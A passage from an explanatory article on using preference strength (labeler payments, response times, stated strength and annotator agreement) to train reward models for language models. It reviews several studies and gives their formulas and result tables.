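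In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the labelers and provided exact score gaps. Training on the gaps produced an average reward 50% higher than training on the choices. Training on the gaps also did better after 2,000 steps than the ordinary method did after more than 14,000. This shows how useful preference strength could be if annotators reported it perfectly.

The results were less clear when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on the real payments:

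| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude, Anthropic's language model, classified the differences as substance or style. Training on payments did better where more was at stake and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both models ranked the preferred response higher only about half the time, about what guessing would achieve, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error margins for these figures. The advantage on the payment-weighted measure also ranged from about 4 to 28 points, depending on how strongly training held the model to its starting point.

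### Whether the payments share a scale

Whitfill and Slocum say that money offers "a natural calibration across labelers", although a dollar matters more to a poorer labeler. They also divide each labeler's values by that labeler's standard deviation, because multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents.

That is true for one person, but rescaling each person separately can change which response has the higher total. Suppose Ana would pay $4 for response a, Joel would pay $20 for response b, and the standard deviations of their payments are $2 and $20. Response b wins by $20 to $4, but a wins by 2 to 1 after each payment is divided by that person's standard deviation. As with stretched ratings, the correction is right only if Joel's larger payments don't reflect larger gains.

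Dividing by a labeler's standard deviation also makes the result depend on which prompts that labeler saw. No two labelers judged the same pair in the training data, so one who got mostly medical questions could have a larger standard deviation for that reason alone, and dividing by it would shrink that labeler's gains. Setting a reference improvement to 1 has a similar problem because it assumes that everyone gains equally from that improvement.

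Whitfill and Slocum can avoid most of this because they want to learn only the developer's preferences. They state in a footnote that they are not aggregating preferences across people. A payment is then a labeler's estimate of how much an improvement matters to the developer, so the labeler's own income and gains are irrelevant. Dividing by the standard deviation is a reasonable way to combine such estimates if the labelers saw similar prompts. Labelers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set, though, so the estimates are rough. If the aim were to add up what users gain, the objection about money would still apply.

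### What response times can reveal

People tend to choose faster when one option is much better than the other. The economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) used this pattern in *Time Will Tell* to recover preferences from noisy choices.

Their idea also works for a group of annotators if everyone's response time falls in the same way as the gain increases. Everyone who answers within two seconds then has a gain above some threshold, whichever response they choose. A developer can count the choices of A and of B made within two seconds, then within three, and so on. If A leads at every cut-off, A must have the higher average utility, because

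average gain from A over B = ∫₀^∞ [S(A, g) − S(B, g)] dg,

where S(A, g) is the share of people who gain more than g from A, and S(B, g) is the share who gain more than g from B. The bracket is never negative if A always leads. The developer doesn't need to know how seconds convert into gains.

The earlier population, in which 60% gain 0.1 from A and 40% gain 1 from B, fails this test because B leads at the short cut-offs and A leads at the long ones. The counts therefore don't establish which response is better, but they do show that the majority who preferred A were slow to choose.

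To get an answer in such cases, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) assumes a specific link between gains and response times. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often use for quick decisions, evidence for the two options builds up with random fluctuations, drifting on average towards the better option at a rate v. The person chooses when the balance of evidence reaches a boundary, b for one option or −b for the other. The drift is faster when the gain is larger, and b is higher for a more cautious person. The chance of choosing the better option is σ(2bv), so the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b.

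Echenique and colleagues prove that a weighted average of choices recovers the average drift, even if each anonymous person gives only one label. Each choice counts as +1 for A or −1 for B, multiplied by a weight that depends on its response time. With b = 1, for example, the weight is 3.0 for a choice that takes 0.25 seconds, 1.0 for 0.5 seconds and about 0.16 for one second. In this theory, using response times removes the distortion that is unavoidable with anonymous choices alone.

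The result requires everyone to have the same boundary b, which Echenique and colleagues compare to assuming a common noise parameter in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose Ana's boundary is 1 and Joel's is 2. The method estimates b from the fastest answers, so with enough data its estimate settles near Ana's value. For small gains, the formula then implies that the method counts Joel's gains at about 11% of their true size, because it attributes his slow answers to weak preferences rather than caution. Ordinary pooling errs in the opposite direction, giving his gains twice the weight of Ana's, because his caution makes his choices more reliable.

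If a developer had enough data to estimate Ana's and Joel's boundaries separately, they could use the response times to remove this error. But an expert's drift may be faster than a beginner's even if both stand to gain equally, so drift is an imperfect measure of gain.

Reading time is another problem, because someone might spend a minute reading two long responses and a second choosing between them. Echenique and colleagues show how to subtract reading time if it is the same for every person and every pair. They leave varying reading times to future work, though they suggest treating length as a feature of the responses.

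They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a small reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences estimated from each participant's choices. With 5,000 anonymous choices, their method came within about 4 degrees of the target's direction, compared with about 6 or 7 degrees for the Bradley–Terry model. The improvement is real but small, and the task is simple. The experiment doesn't test whether preference strengths are comparable between people, because the angle ignores overall scale and the target was already in units of each participant's own noise.

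### Comparing times within one annotator

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid converting seconds into gains. They assume only that, among similar comparisons by the same person, a faster choice usually means a stronger preference. Their method has five steps:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups in which times should mean roughly the same thing, such as one annotator's judgments of texts of similar length.
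2. Write each comparison as a winner and a loser.
3. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
4. Add an imaginary comparison with a strength of zero at the bottom of the ranking.
5. Train the reward model so that the gaps between winners' and losers' scores make these rankings likely under the Plackett–Luce model.

If a group has two comparisons, with a score gap of s₁ for the faster choice and s₂ for the slower one, the probability of the ranking is

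e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1).

Gaps of 2 and 1 give the ranking a probability of 49%, while gaps of 1 and 2 give it 22%. Ordinary reward model training would score both sets of gaps the same, because they predict the two choices equally well. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes σ(s), the usual Bradley–Terry probability.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on simulated annotators. They measured the correlation between the true and the predicted sizes of utility gaps, ignoring which option came out ahead. These are averages over 100 simulated datasets in which choices followed the Bradley–Terry model:

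| Method | Annotators equally fast | Annotators differ in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Times ranked within each annotator | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Times ranked across all annotators | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Times converted to gap sizes by one formula | 0.69 | 0.24 |

The conversion formula did best when all annotators were equally fast, because the same formula had generated the response times. When annotators differed in speed, both methods that compared times between people did worse than using no times. Ranking times within each annotator did almost as well as before. Across three kinds of simulated data, this ranking method needed only 61–83% as many comparisons as the ordinary method to predict choices or gap sizes equally well.

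The method does not compare annotators with each other. If Joel took ten times as long over everything, his rankings and the trained model would stay the same. The method also fits one set of scores to everybody. Response times can therefore help show that a medical error matters more than a clumsy phrase, but not that the error matters more to Ana than to Joel.

### Three measures on the same real comparisons

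For a test with real annotators, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, which has four judgments of each pair and 227 annotators in total. Each judgment includes the time taken and whether the preference was slight or clear. A third possible measure of strength was how far the four annotators agreed. They trained reward models with each measure and averaged the scores on RewardBench 2, a separate test for reward models, over 30 runs:

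| Measure of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None, choices only | 52.6% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than random numbers. The recorded times included the extra questions annotators had to answer about each pair, such as justifying their choice, which probably hid much of the signal. For a typical annotator, time also had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement, which Kaufmann and colleagues used as a stand-in for true preference strength. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. Response times might be more useful if annotators only had to choose, as in most laboratory experiments.

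Stated strength improved on choices alone by 0.6 points, which is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.41). This result is weaker than Whitfill and Slocum's for payments, but an annotator who can only answer "slight" or "clear" gives much less detail than one who names a price.

Agreement among annotators was the only measure that clearly helped. Training with it matched the ordinary method's final score using about 30% fewer pairs, though each pair needed four annotators instead of one. The extra judgments don't seem to explain the whole improvement, because adding the same agreement scores to the ordinary loss raised the ordinary method's result by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

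However, agreement among annotators doesn't measure how strongly each of them prefers a response. Four people may all prefer the response without a spelling mistake even though none of them minds the mistake much. They may also split evenly over advice that one of them badly needs. A reward model trained on agreement would learn a large difference in reward in the first case and a small one in the second.
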